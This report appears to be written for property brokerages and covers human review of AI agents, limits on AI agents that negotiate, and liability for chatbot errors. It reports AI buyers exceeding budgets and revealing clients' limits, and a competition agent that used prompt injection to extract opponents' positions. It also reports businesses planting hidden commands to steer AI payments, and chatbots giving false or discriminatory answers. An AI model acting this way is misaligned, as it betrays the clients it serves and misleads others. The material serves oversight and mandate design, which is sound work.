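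Holstein and colleagues paid 180 people to classify distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The flat bonus slightly lowered accuracy, from 64.3% to 63.2%, and some people admitted choosing to "solve" images on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. A third group earned 3p, plus 6p for solving images on which the AI was unsure. Their overall accuracy was only slightly higher (65.3%), but on images where people tend to beat the AI, it rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. They also finished fewer images. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a general bonus for accuracy neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced over-reliance.

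*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small-business lending, found that judging loan officers on the quality as well as the quantity of their loans made better use of what they knew about borrowers, but also worsened the effect of their cognitive limits. A brokerage should therefore never pay licensees for each message they approve. It should reward careful work on the messages where they know more than the software, and give them enough time to do it.

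### Judging first and sampling afterwards

A licensee who writes down her own valuation before she sees the AI's cannot anchor on the AI's figure. Holstein and colleagues mention such "forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer, among several methods that have shown promise but have not ended over-reliance. The best argument for using them in property work is that anchoring is so strong. Valuing a house from scratch takes far longer than reading a message, so this method is best kept for valuations and decisions to refuse tenants or borrowers.

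The firm can test whether it needs the method by hiding the AI's figure in a random fifth of valuations until the licensee has entered her own. If licensees' figures differ from the AI's by an average of $25,000 when it is hidden and $8,000 when it is shown, the AI's figure is influencing them heavily. Whether that is bad depends on which turn out closer to the sale prices, the AI's figures or the ones licensees entered without seeing them.

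*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes a similar comparison among reviewers who check claims in lawsuits that the defendant never answered. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. After making her own judgment, a licensee should therefore see the AI's answer and be free to change her mind.

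Sampling completed work can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes taking random samples of AI-generated work and recording the defects, their severity, how long they took to find and whether a person had reviewed the item. The sample has to be large. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, about 0.4% of the brokerage's sent messages are wrong, and a sample of 50 has an 82% chance of containing none. If they catch only 40%, the chance is still 55%. A sample of 500 would contain about two errors in the first case and six in the second. Checking 500 messages at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, which a small firm could spread over a quarter.

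### Measuring the review

Many firms will look first at how often reviewers approve the agent's work, because the software records it automatically. An approval rate of 99% is compatible with very different reviews, as these invented results for 1,000 messages show:

| | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Correct drafts rejected | Errors reaching clients | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
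| Good agent, confused reviewer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 99% |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 99% |

The override rate, the share of items that a reviewer changes or refuses, has the same weakness. It becomes useful once someone checks a sample of the overrides to see which were right. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), on loan decisions, recommends that banks set rules for overriding the AI and regularly review how overrides affect mistaken approvals and rejections.

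Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, but small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 27 of 30, her score is 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. If the drafts contain 1,000 errors a year, between about 20 and 270 could reach clients. A reviewer whose true rate is 80% would catch 27 or more about one time in eight. If the first reviewer catches only 23 of 30 the next month, the drop could easily be due to chance.

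Catching 270 of 300 seeded errors would narrow the range to about 86% to 93%, but at two seeded errors a day the test takes 150 working days. The firm can reach 300 sooner by pooling results from several reviewers, though this hides differences between them. It should still report each kind of error separately, because a reviewer who catches 27 of 30 may have caught all 20 typing errors and wrong facts but only seven of the ten broken rules.

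Time spent per item gives the quickest warning that reviewers aren't reading what they approve. A 300-word message takes about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so a licensee who approves it in 15 seconds has not read it all. The firm should count how many approvals are this fast, because a few long reviews can hide them in an average. It should also measure the time a message is open on the reviewer's screen separately from the time it spends in the queue. At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, even as the share of reviews with comments fell.

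### When to change the review or withdraw the AI agent

No single measure is enough to identify the problem, so the firm should read them together.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall, but reviewers still catch seeded errors | The agent has improved | Confirm it with a sample before reducing review |
| Overrides and the catch rate both fall | Complacency | Shorten review sessions, discuss the missed errors and test again |
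| The whole team misses one kind of error | Nobody knows the rule, or the screen hides it | Teach the rule, or have the software check it |
| One reviewer catches far fewer than the others over several months | Overload or missing knowledge | Cut her load, train her and keep her off high-risk items until she improves |
| Many approvals are too fast to be real | Too many messages | Limit how many the agent may draft, or add staff |
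| A serious error reaches a client | A gap in the review, the agent or both | Stop the agent doing that task and search for similar cases |

A firm can withdraw an agent from some tasks and keep it on others. If the agent keeps misstating lease terms, a brokerage can stop it from answering questions about leases but let it continue booking viewings. Before launch, the firm should write down what will trigger a withdrawal, such as one unauthorised promise about price or errors in more than 1% of sampled messages, and what evidence would justify reinstating the agent. Otherwise, a manager who depends on the time the agent saves will have to decide under pressure whether the latest error was serious enough to justify withdrawal.

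Banks seem poorly prepared for this step, although the best-known figure overstates what they reported. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* draws on the same Wolters Kluwer survey, which asked in which area of incident response a bank was least prepared. The 72% combines the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators and the 34% who chose procedures for shutting a model down. A bank could have a working off-switch and still name shutdown procedures as its weakest area. Any firm can test its own preparedness by switching the agent off on a quiet morning and seeing what stops working.

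The firm also needs people to take over the task if it withdraws the agent. At four minutes a message, writing 200 by hand takes 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, which the brokerage's two reviewers could nearly manage with some help. At 400 messages, it would need more than five people. If it has doubled the volume and still employs only two reviewers, it cannot withdraw the agent without leaving clients unanswered, and will be tempted to keep the agent running even after the tests show that the agent should be stopped.

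## Setting limits on an agent that negotiates for a client

A firm that withdraws a faulty AI agent can correct most of its messages, but it may be unable to take back a price the agent has agreed to, because a message in a negotiation can commit the client. The message also reveals something about what the client would accept, and the firm cannot undo that disclosure. If the other side uses an AI agent too, the two agents could reach a deal within a minute, before either licensee has looked at the negotiation.

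The client's main protection is a mandate with clear limits. To write one, a firm needs to know when software can legally bind a client and what mistakes AI agents make when they negotiate.

### When software can make a contract

In most of the United States, two programs can make a binding contract that no person has read. The rule comes from section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly every state has enacted. Under Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, the parties' "electronic agents" (the Act's term for such software) can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also make a contract, as when a tenant accepts terms from a landlord's chatbot. Under Arizona's version, *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts*, the law that applies to such a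 contract still determines its terms.

Section 14 only stops the buyers from arguing that they aren't bound because nobody read the messages. The seller would still have to show that the program acted with the buyers' authority. A buyer's broker normally has no authority to sign for the buyers, and the broker's software has no more authority than the broker. But if the buyers have let an AI agent send three offers in their name, the seller can reasonably argue that they authorised the fourth.

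Sales of land have a further safeguard, because an AI agent that writes "we accept $470,000" does not normally commit its client to buying the house. US courts generally won't enforce a contract to buy land against someone who has not signed a written document. In England, both parties must sign a document containing all the agreed terms, so a buyer who agrees a price by email can usually withdraw until the parties exchange contracts.

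This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because US law accepts electronic signatures, and even a typed name at the end of an email can count as one if the sender meant it to. A brokerage should therefore deny its agent access to the signing software and have every message state that nobody is bound until both sides sign a contract. Short leases are riskier, since many states require no signed document for a lease of a year or less. If the leasing chatbot described earlier had offered twelve months at $2,250 and the woman had accepted, the owner might have had to honour the lease.

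Section 10 of the Act mainly protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. A customer can cancel if a website gave her no chance to correct a mistyped figure, provided that she reports the error promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. A client whose own AI agent makes the mistake has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

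The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), treats a program's actions as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties agree otherwise. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. A seller who receives an offer of $4,680,000 for a $468,000 house should know that something is wrong. An offer of $486,000 looks ordinary, so the rule would probably not help buyers whose agent had swapped two digits. The model law has no force until a legislature adopts it.

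### Agents that break their budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other, and with copies of themselves, over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its own budget, and the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers told each buyer to get the lowest price it could, to refuse any deal above its budget, and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. They used 50 products and gave the buyer five budgets for each, from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

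AI buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, as it is for most people hoping to bargain. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but exceeded its budget in 2.73% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker negotiator, had the lowest rate. At o3's rate, a brokerage that ran 400 negotiations a year would agree to a price above the client's limit about 11 times.

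Generous budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers disclosed their budget when the seller asked, the seller raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. The o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek models did not overpay this way. Across all the models, though, buyers with more to spend got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. Part of that gap probably exists because a buyer with little money can complete only cheap deals. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with large budgets accept a price as soon as it fell below their limit, without trying for a better one.

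A client who tells an AI agent her top price may pay more than she needed to, even if the agent never exceeds that price.

### When one side has the better agent

The quality of the other side's agent matters too. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 purchases that every pairing of models had completed. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, prices were 1% to 2% higher when a weaker model bought from it and 7% to 14% lower when a weaker model sold to it. These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to houses, because the average price was about $1.4 million in a sample that included electronics, so a few expensive properties must have dominated it. For a sense of scale, 2% of a $500,000 house is $10,000 and 14% is $70,000. A seller still seems to have more to lose from a weak agent than a buyer does.

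The AI developer Anthropic found a similar gap with real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an AI agent with $100 to spend in an office market in December 2025. The software interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and after that nobody could intervene. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included snowboards, books and ping-pong balls.

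Anthropic also ran three versions of the market only for research. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly did not notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced, while Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A brokerage therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find out that its agent bargains badly. It could instead run the same mock negotiations with two models and compare the prices.

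In Project Deal, a pilot run by Anthropic, agents using the company's own models traded low-value goods between employees who had volunteered. Anthropic states in a footnote that this is not how it thinks agents should be deployed. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A home buyer's agent that negotiated on two houses at once could similarly commit the client to both, so its mandate should authorise only one purchase.

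### Instructions, tricks and the first offer

Instructions may matter less than clients expect. In one study, some Anthropic employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices after the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices those employees had set.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that instructions made a larger difference. They ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer or the sale of a chair. Agents with friendlier instructions reached agreement more often but on worse terms for themselves, while more assertive agents got better terms when they reached a deal. The two studies are compatible because Vaccaro and colleagues gave everyone the same model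 and let people refine detailed strategies, while Anthropic's employees mostly expressed a preference about style.

A home buyer may do better by walking away from a deal, so a high rate of agreement is a poor goal. A brokerage that judges its AI agent by completed purchases could choose instructions that make the agent pleasant to deal with but lead buyers to pay more.

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, which hides commands in a message so that another AI system obeys them. It made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with, which kept it from winning overall. The entry with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and had safeguards against disclosing its plans. It reached agreement 81% of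 the time and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

Similar tricks can influence an agent before it starts to bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. One description claimed a competitor had closed because of an E. coli outbreak. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden commands, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

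All the models strongly preferred the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't harm a customer, so these rates alone don't prove a loss. But when the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers, after subtracting what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

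A seller with three bidders should not let an AI agent respond to offers as they arrive. The brokerage can set a deadline, hold the offers until then and have the agent lay them out side by side for the seller and the licensee. Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents should assist people with high-stakes transactions rather than decide for them.

### Whether newer models still make these mistakes

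Vendors have released newer models since these four experiments, so the percentages do not describe AI agents on sale in late 2026. The experiments do show that models improved unevenly. In the simulated market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation better than any other model but accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. Project Deal, the most recent of the four, still found a gap between a developer's large and small models.

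A firm can test the model it uses by running mock negotiations in which the seller's lowest price is just above the buyer's limit, so the only right result is no deal. If the agent stays within its limit in all of 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, which is low enough for small purchases but not for houses.

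### A $50 million sale

AI can also disrupt a negotiation when it only gives advice. Dwell reported that Ryan Serhant, a New York broker and television personality, said a $50 million deal of his collapsed at the last minute after the buyer and seller both asked ChatGPT about the price. ChatGPT reportedly told the seller to ask for more and the buyer that the property was overpriced.

The story rests on Serhant's account, and he earns his living from the kind of advice that ChatGPT would replace. Large sales also fall through for many reasons. Still, the story is plausible because a chatbot's answer tends to depend on how a question is phrased. A seller who asks whether he is selling for too little and a buyer who asks whether she is paying too much could easily get opposite assessments of the same price.

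Megan Brenn-White, who leads a team of real estate agents in New York State, told Dwell that buyers were asking for "wild numbers" after inspections. She gave the example of a roof that a contractor might quote at $30,000 but a chatbot priced at $70,000. A buyer who used the chatbot's figure to negotiate repairs would ask for $40,000 too much, and the seller might well refuse to continue.

Before bargaining starts, a brokerage can agree with its client on the evidence for the price and record it in the file. The brokerage can't stop the client from asking a chatbot, but if the client then has doubts the night before signing, the licensee can compare the chatbot's answer with five recent sales that the client has already seen.

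### Bounded and revocable consent

Mills proposes letting consumers give an AI agent "bounded, revocable consent" to act for them. UK open banking already lets customers give consent that is limited in time and scope, and cancel it later. But it is designed for a person to click "approve", whereas an AI agent may act days or weeks after the customer gave it instructions. Mills therefore wants firms to be able to check, when an agent acts, that its authority is still valid and covers that action.

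The UK has no standard way to do this across financial services, and no register of the firms that operate AI agents. If an agent applies for a product, the bank cannot reliably tell it from an impostor. Mills recommends developing common standards through open finance, the planned extension of data sharing beyond bank accounts, but he acknowledges that this may take longer than the spread of AI agents. He lists six building blocks for delegated finance, which also make a useful checklist for a home purchase:

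| Building block | What it could mean for a home buyer |
|---|---|
| Data | An accurate record of what the buyers want, reliable sale prices, and a log of what the agent achieved |
| Identity | A way for the seller's side to confirm with the brokerage that the agent acts for these buyers |
| Authorisation and delegation | A mandate with limits, an end date and a way to cancel it |
| Payments | No deposit leaves the buyers' account without their own approval |
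| Liability attribution | A written agreement on who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its mandate |
| Supervision and audit | A copy of every message, stored with the version of the mandate in force at the time |

The record of what the buyers want is the easiest of these to neglect. Mills warns that an agent with poor information about its goal will pursue the wrong objective competently. If the buyers' file lists "lowest price" as the goal but they really need to move before the school year starts, the agent could lose the house by trying to save them $3,000.

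### A mandate for two home buyers

A couple want a house listed at $485,000. Their licensee's comparison of recent sales suggests that it is worth about $465,000, but they like it enough to go higher. She writes the mandate with them in six steps:

1. They settle the most they would pay, which is $475,000. The licensee records this where the AI agent cannot read it. The agent gets only a limit for the current round, starting at $455,000.
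2. They list the terms that may move. Completion can be on any day from 1 September to 15 October, and the agent may discuss which appliances stay. The mortgage and inspection conditions are fixed.
3. They decide what the agent may disclose. It can confirm that a lender has approved them in principle. It cannot give the amount of the loan, their top price, the date their lease ends or the names of other houses they have seen.
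4. They restrict the mandate to this house and one purchase.
5. They set an end date, 6 p.m. on Friday. Either buyer can cancel sooner by sending the word "stop".
6. They list what has to come back to a person: every offer and acceptance, any change to a fixed term, any claim that there is another bidder, any question about their finances, and any message that seems to contain commands for software.

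The most important choice is to hide the client's top price from the agent. An agent that has never seen the figure cannot reveal it to a persistent seller or through a prompt injection, and cannot stop bargaining just because the price has fallen below it. The agent may still exceed the limit it is given for the round, since Zhu and colleagues found that agents broke tight budgets more often than generous ones. The brokerage's email system therefore holds the same limit and blocks any higher offer.

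The arrangement is slower than giving the agent one figure and letting it bargain, because the licensee has to set a new limit for each round. It also leaves the agent with the fairly modest work of drafting offers, discussing dates and appliances, and keeping the record. This is deliberate, because an accepted offer is hard to undo and software that settles a price for a client may be doing licensed work.

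### Three rounds of offers

| Round | Limit given to the agent | Buyers' offer | Seller's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $455,000 | $455,000, both conditions, completion on 14 September | $480,000, and a question about the buyers' maximum |
| 2 | $464,000 | $463,000, both conditions, completion on 30 September | $472,000, but without the mortgage condition |
| 3 | $470,000 | $468,000, both conditions, with the lender's decision due within 21 days | $470,000, with everything else agreed |

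The buyers' AI agent drafts the opening offer on Monday, and the buyers and the licensee approve it. The seller's AI agent replies within seconds, asking for $480,000 and adding that the sale would go faster if it knew the most the buyers could borrow. Because this is a request for financial information, the system alerts the licensee, and the buyers' AI agent sends only a sentence the licensee wrote in advance: "Our clients do not share that information."

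The seller's agent has also mentioned that a later completion would help. The AI agent is allowed to change the date, so it proposes 30 September, which doesn't disadvantage the buyers. The buyers and the licensee raise the limit to $464,000, and the AI agent drafts an offer of $463,000.

Tuesday's reply is the dangerous one because the seller wants to remove the mortgage condition. If the lender then refused the loan, the buyers could lose their $10,000 deposit and might owe more. A program that checked only the price would accept, because $472,000 is below the buyers' maximum. The licensee thinks there is about a one in twenty chance of a refusal, which makes the average loss $500. Even with an average loss that small, the buyers can't afford to take the risk just to end the negotiation, because they would need the $10,000 for any other house.

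Changing a fixed term sends the matter back to a person, so the licensee phones the seller's licensee. She learns that an earlier buyer's mortgage fell through after seven weeks. The seller is worried about another long wait, and neither AI agent has mentioned it. The buyers' lender says it can decide within 21 days, and the licensee adds that deadline to the mortgage condition. On Wednesday she sends the third offer, at $468,000. The seller asks for $470,000, and the buyers agree. They pay $5,000 less than their maximum and keep both conditions.

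Suppose instead that one of the buyers loses her job on Wednesday evening, while the seller is still considering the $468,000 offer, and texts "stop". The system cancels the mandate and blocks any further message from the agent, but it does not withdraw the offer, and a seller who hasn't heard about the cancellation may still accept it. The licensee therefore has to withdraw the offer herself, in writing, that evening. If the seller accepts first, the buyers can usually still back out as long as they have not signed the contract, so the agent should have no access to their signatures.

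## Who answers for a wrong answer, booking or recommendation

A client who loses money because of an AI agent's mistake will usually have a claim against the firm that deployed the agent, even if a vendor built the software. The firm can then try to recover the loss from its vendor or insurer. Judges have ruled mainly on wrong answers. The main disputes over bookings and recommendations were settled, so the law on those tasks is less certain.

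### A chatbot's wrong answer about a fare

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website that day. The airline's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline paid nothing.

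To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link did not help Air Canada, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

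Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. He seems to have made two C$10 arithmetic errors in the airline's favour, since the fares and charges he lists give a loss of C$670.88.

The decision has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, points out that it did not come from a court. It does not bind South African courts, and no reported case there has tested the question, according to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a firm is negligent if it tests its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gets one answer wrong.

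Much more money is at stake in a property sale. Suppose a brokerage's chatbot wrongly tells a buyer that a flat has a parking space. She pays $400,000 for a flat that is worth $385,000 without one. Rivers measured loss by comparing the price paid with the market value, so her loss would be $15,000. She would find it harder than Moffatt to show that she reasonably relied on the chatbot, because a court may expect a home buyer to read the contract and visit the building.

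### Rulings from Germany and China

A German court has since reached a similar result under a different law. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot, which booked appointments and answered questions, described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). After the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW complained, the clinic admitted the statements were false, called them a regrettable technical oversight and changed the chatbot to prevent them, but it would not sign a promise never to repeat them.

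In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). It treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, as the law firm Härting reports. Because the case concerned unfair competition, the association did not have to find a patient who had lost money. As of June the judgment was not final, and the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

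In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a user who sued over an AI system's false answer. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked the system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he proved it wrong, it offered him compensation and suggested that he sue, Sixth Tone reports. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise by itself and that the developer had not authorised it to make one. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the court's approach as fault-based and says the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

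These rulings can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares to its own customer, and the clinic's chatbot described the clinic's own doctors, whereas Liang had asked a general AI system about a university its provider did not run. A brokerage's chatbot that describes the brokerage's listings is much closer to Air Canada's. Liang's argument about a promise might have a better chance in the United States, where software can make a binding contract if a firm has authorised it.

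Disclaimers may not protect firms much. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims about companies in its AI-written search summaries (LG München I, 2026). Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*, and Google said it would appeal. The ruling is only indirect guidance on clients who rely on a wrong answer, because the companies in that case were the subject of the false claims and had not relied on them.

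A disclaimer may not cover a chatbot's errors. Bozzuto, a landlord in the Washington area, uses a chatbot called Ivy Lane. Several times in March 2026, the chatbot quoted a lower rent for a one-bedroom flat than the property's website did, according to the newsletter Forney's Findings. Its emails warn that rents are "subject to change", which covers later changes but not errors in the current quote. Bozzuto did not respond when the newsletter asked which price the company would honour. Joel Cohn, of Washington's Office of the Tenant Advocate, thinks that misinformation from a landlord is generally punishable anyway and that using AI "is no defense".

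### Applicants whom a leasing agent turned away

A firm can resolve a double booking with little more than an apology. It is more dangerous if an AI agent wrongly refuses to deal with someone, because the refusal leaves no booking in anyone's calendar and the firm may never notice.

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a Housing Choice Voucher, wanted to rent a flat in Wheeling, near Chicago, from Harbor Group, which manages properties across the US. The voucher is federal money that covers part of a low-income tenant's rent. An AI leasing agent told her that the company would not accept it, according to Open Communities (2024), the fair housing charity she complained to. The charity investigated about 100 properties, and in September 2023 it and Richardson sued Harbor Group and PERQ, the software's vendor, in a federal court in Illinois. The case is *Open Communities et al v. Harbor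 Group Management Co., LLC et al*, number 1:23-cv-14070 (Law360, 2023).

The complaint alleged that the companies "intentionally employed" PERQ's system to communicate a blanket policy against vouchers (quoted in Carey, 2023). In its announcement, *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), Open Communities called the software "preprogrammed". If so, the AI agent did what somebody had set it up to do. Even a reviewer who read every conversation would have approved them all if they thought the policy was lawful.

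Illinois law bans discrimination by source of income, but the federal Fair Housing Act does not list source of income as a protected trait. The plaintiffs therefore argued that refusing vouchers had a disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral policy harmed a protected group far more than others without good reason. They cited the fact that 85% of voucher holders in the Chicago area are Black, according to The Daily Northwestern (2024). An executive order of April 2025 told US agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private groups can still bring such cases under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Act in 2015.

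The parties settled in January 2024 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Evanston Now quotes its main terms:

- Harbor Group agreed not to refuse applicants solely because of their source of income. For two years, it would report its voucher applications and refusals in eight states to Open Communities.
- PERQ agreed not to supply any of its clients with leasing software whose responses break the Fair Housing Act by automatically refusing voucher holders.
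- Open Communities would help both companies write the AI's answers about vouchers.
- The defendants admitted nothing and stated that they had settled "solely to avoid the cost of additional litigation".

The settlement amount is confidential. No court decided whether Harbor Group or PERQ had chosen the policy, or whether either had broken the law. But PERQ's promise covers all its clients, so the settlement may have protected tenants of landlords who were not part of the case. The D.C. Attorney General obtained a similar commitment from Entrata, a property software company that also ran a leasing call centre. Entrata had to review its tenant questions for clients in every US jurisdiction that bans this kind of discrimination.

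Sending every voucher question to a person could discriminate, even though it looks cautious. An opinion article in the trade publication Multifamily Dive warned that a landlord might serve most applicants immediately but make a protected group wait 48 hours. If other applicants can book at once, the AI agent should book a viewing for the voucher holder too and pass on only her question about the paperwork.

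An appointment can also come too late. In May 2025 the property manager Home365 agreed to pay $30,000 in restitution to Pennsylvania tenants, some of whom had blamed delayed repairs on the AI platform it used, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Reaches Settlement with Property Management Company Regarding A.I.-Based Platform* (2025). The allegations also covered unreturned deposits, so the total does not show how much was for the delays. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania AG Reaches Settlement With AI-Based Property Management Platform* (2025) reports that the Attorney General said those who choose to use AI must make sure it works effectively.

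### Recommendations that do not suit the client

SafeRent sold landlords a score for each rental applicant. In May 2022, two Black women with housing vouchers sued SafeRent and a property manager that used its scores, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. In July 2023, the court held that the Fair Housing Act applied to SafeRent and that the plaintiffs had a plausible claim against both companies, according to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al*. A vendor could therefore face a discrimination claim over its software's recommendations even though the landlord made the final decision.

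In November 2024 SafeRent settled for more than $2.2 million and agreed to withdraw parts of its product. It admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful, according to Fortune (2024). The case ended before a trial, so no court decided that discriminatory results were enough for liability, although the Multifamily Dive article treats the case as proof that they were.

No comparable ruling has settled who pays when an AI agent recommends an unsuitable financial product, but the ordinary test for suitability needs little change. A regulator or court compares the product with what the firm knew about the client, or should have asked, at the time of the recommendation, so a product that later does badly may still have been suitable.

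One example is the saver whose AI agent moved her house deposit into a ninety-day account. If the deposit was £40,000 and the couple had to borrow that sum for the 69 days from completion until the notice ran out, the interest at 10% a year would be about £756. With an £800 loan fee added and £49 of extra savings interest subtracted, they would lose about £1,507.

It makes no difference to the client's claim that software chose the account. If the firm never asked when she needed the money, it should pay, because an adviser would have asked. If it did ask and she answered "not for at least a year", her claim is much weaker.

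A firm can have a conflict of interest even when software makes the recommendation, because the firm chose the software's data and goals. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought such a case over Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, a service that automatically chooses investments. The service kept part of each client's money in cash, which earned income for Schwab's own bank. The SEC found that Schwab had not told clients that its own analysis showed the cash would lower their returns in most market conditions. Schwab paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

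An AI agent could develop the same conflict without anyone planning it. A firm can test for this by running the agent on the cases of 200 past clients twice, once with commission data and once without. If the agent recommends the commission-paying product to 35% of clients with the data and 20% without it, commission is probably influencing it. The firm should then remove the data, because disclosing the commission would not improve the recommendations. If the firm is legally the client's agent, it may also have to give the client any commission she did not agree to, even if she lost nothing.

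### Dividing the loss between the firm and its vendor

The client's claim is a separate question from how the loss is divided afterwards. The table shows the usual position, which varies by contract and country.

| | What they answer for | Who can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | What the AI agent tells clients and does for them | Clients and regulators |
| Supervising licensee | How she set up and supervised the work | The licensing regulator, and sometimes the client |
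| Reviewer | Doing the checks assigned to her with reasonable care | Her employer, and the regulator if she is licensed |
| Vendor | Defects in the product and promises in the contract | The firm, and sometimes regulators or the people harmed |

An employer normally pays for losses caused by an employee's careless review. But many US real estate licensees are independent contractors, so a client may sue the licensee as well as the brokerage, and the licensee's contract with the brokerage may require the licensee to pay part of the loss.

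Firms were already responsible for their suppliers' mistakes. The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *Cautionary Tales* points out that if a web developer makes the brokerage's name too small on its website, the State Real Estate Commission fines the licensee. It also reports that the State Board of Medicine has taken action against the chatbot company Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, after one of its characters claimed to be a licensed medical professional and gave an invented licence number. The case is only an accusation so far, but it shows that a licensing board can pursue a vendor directly, a possibility that California's real estate advisory does not mention.

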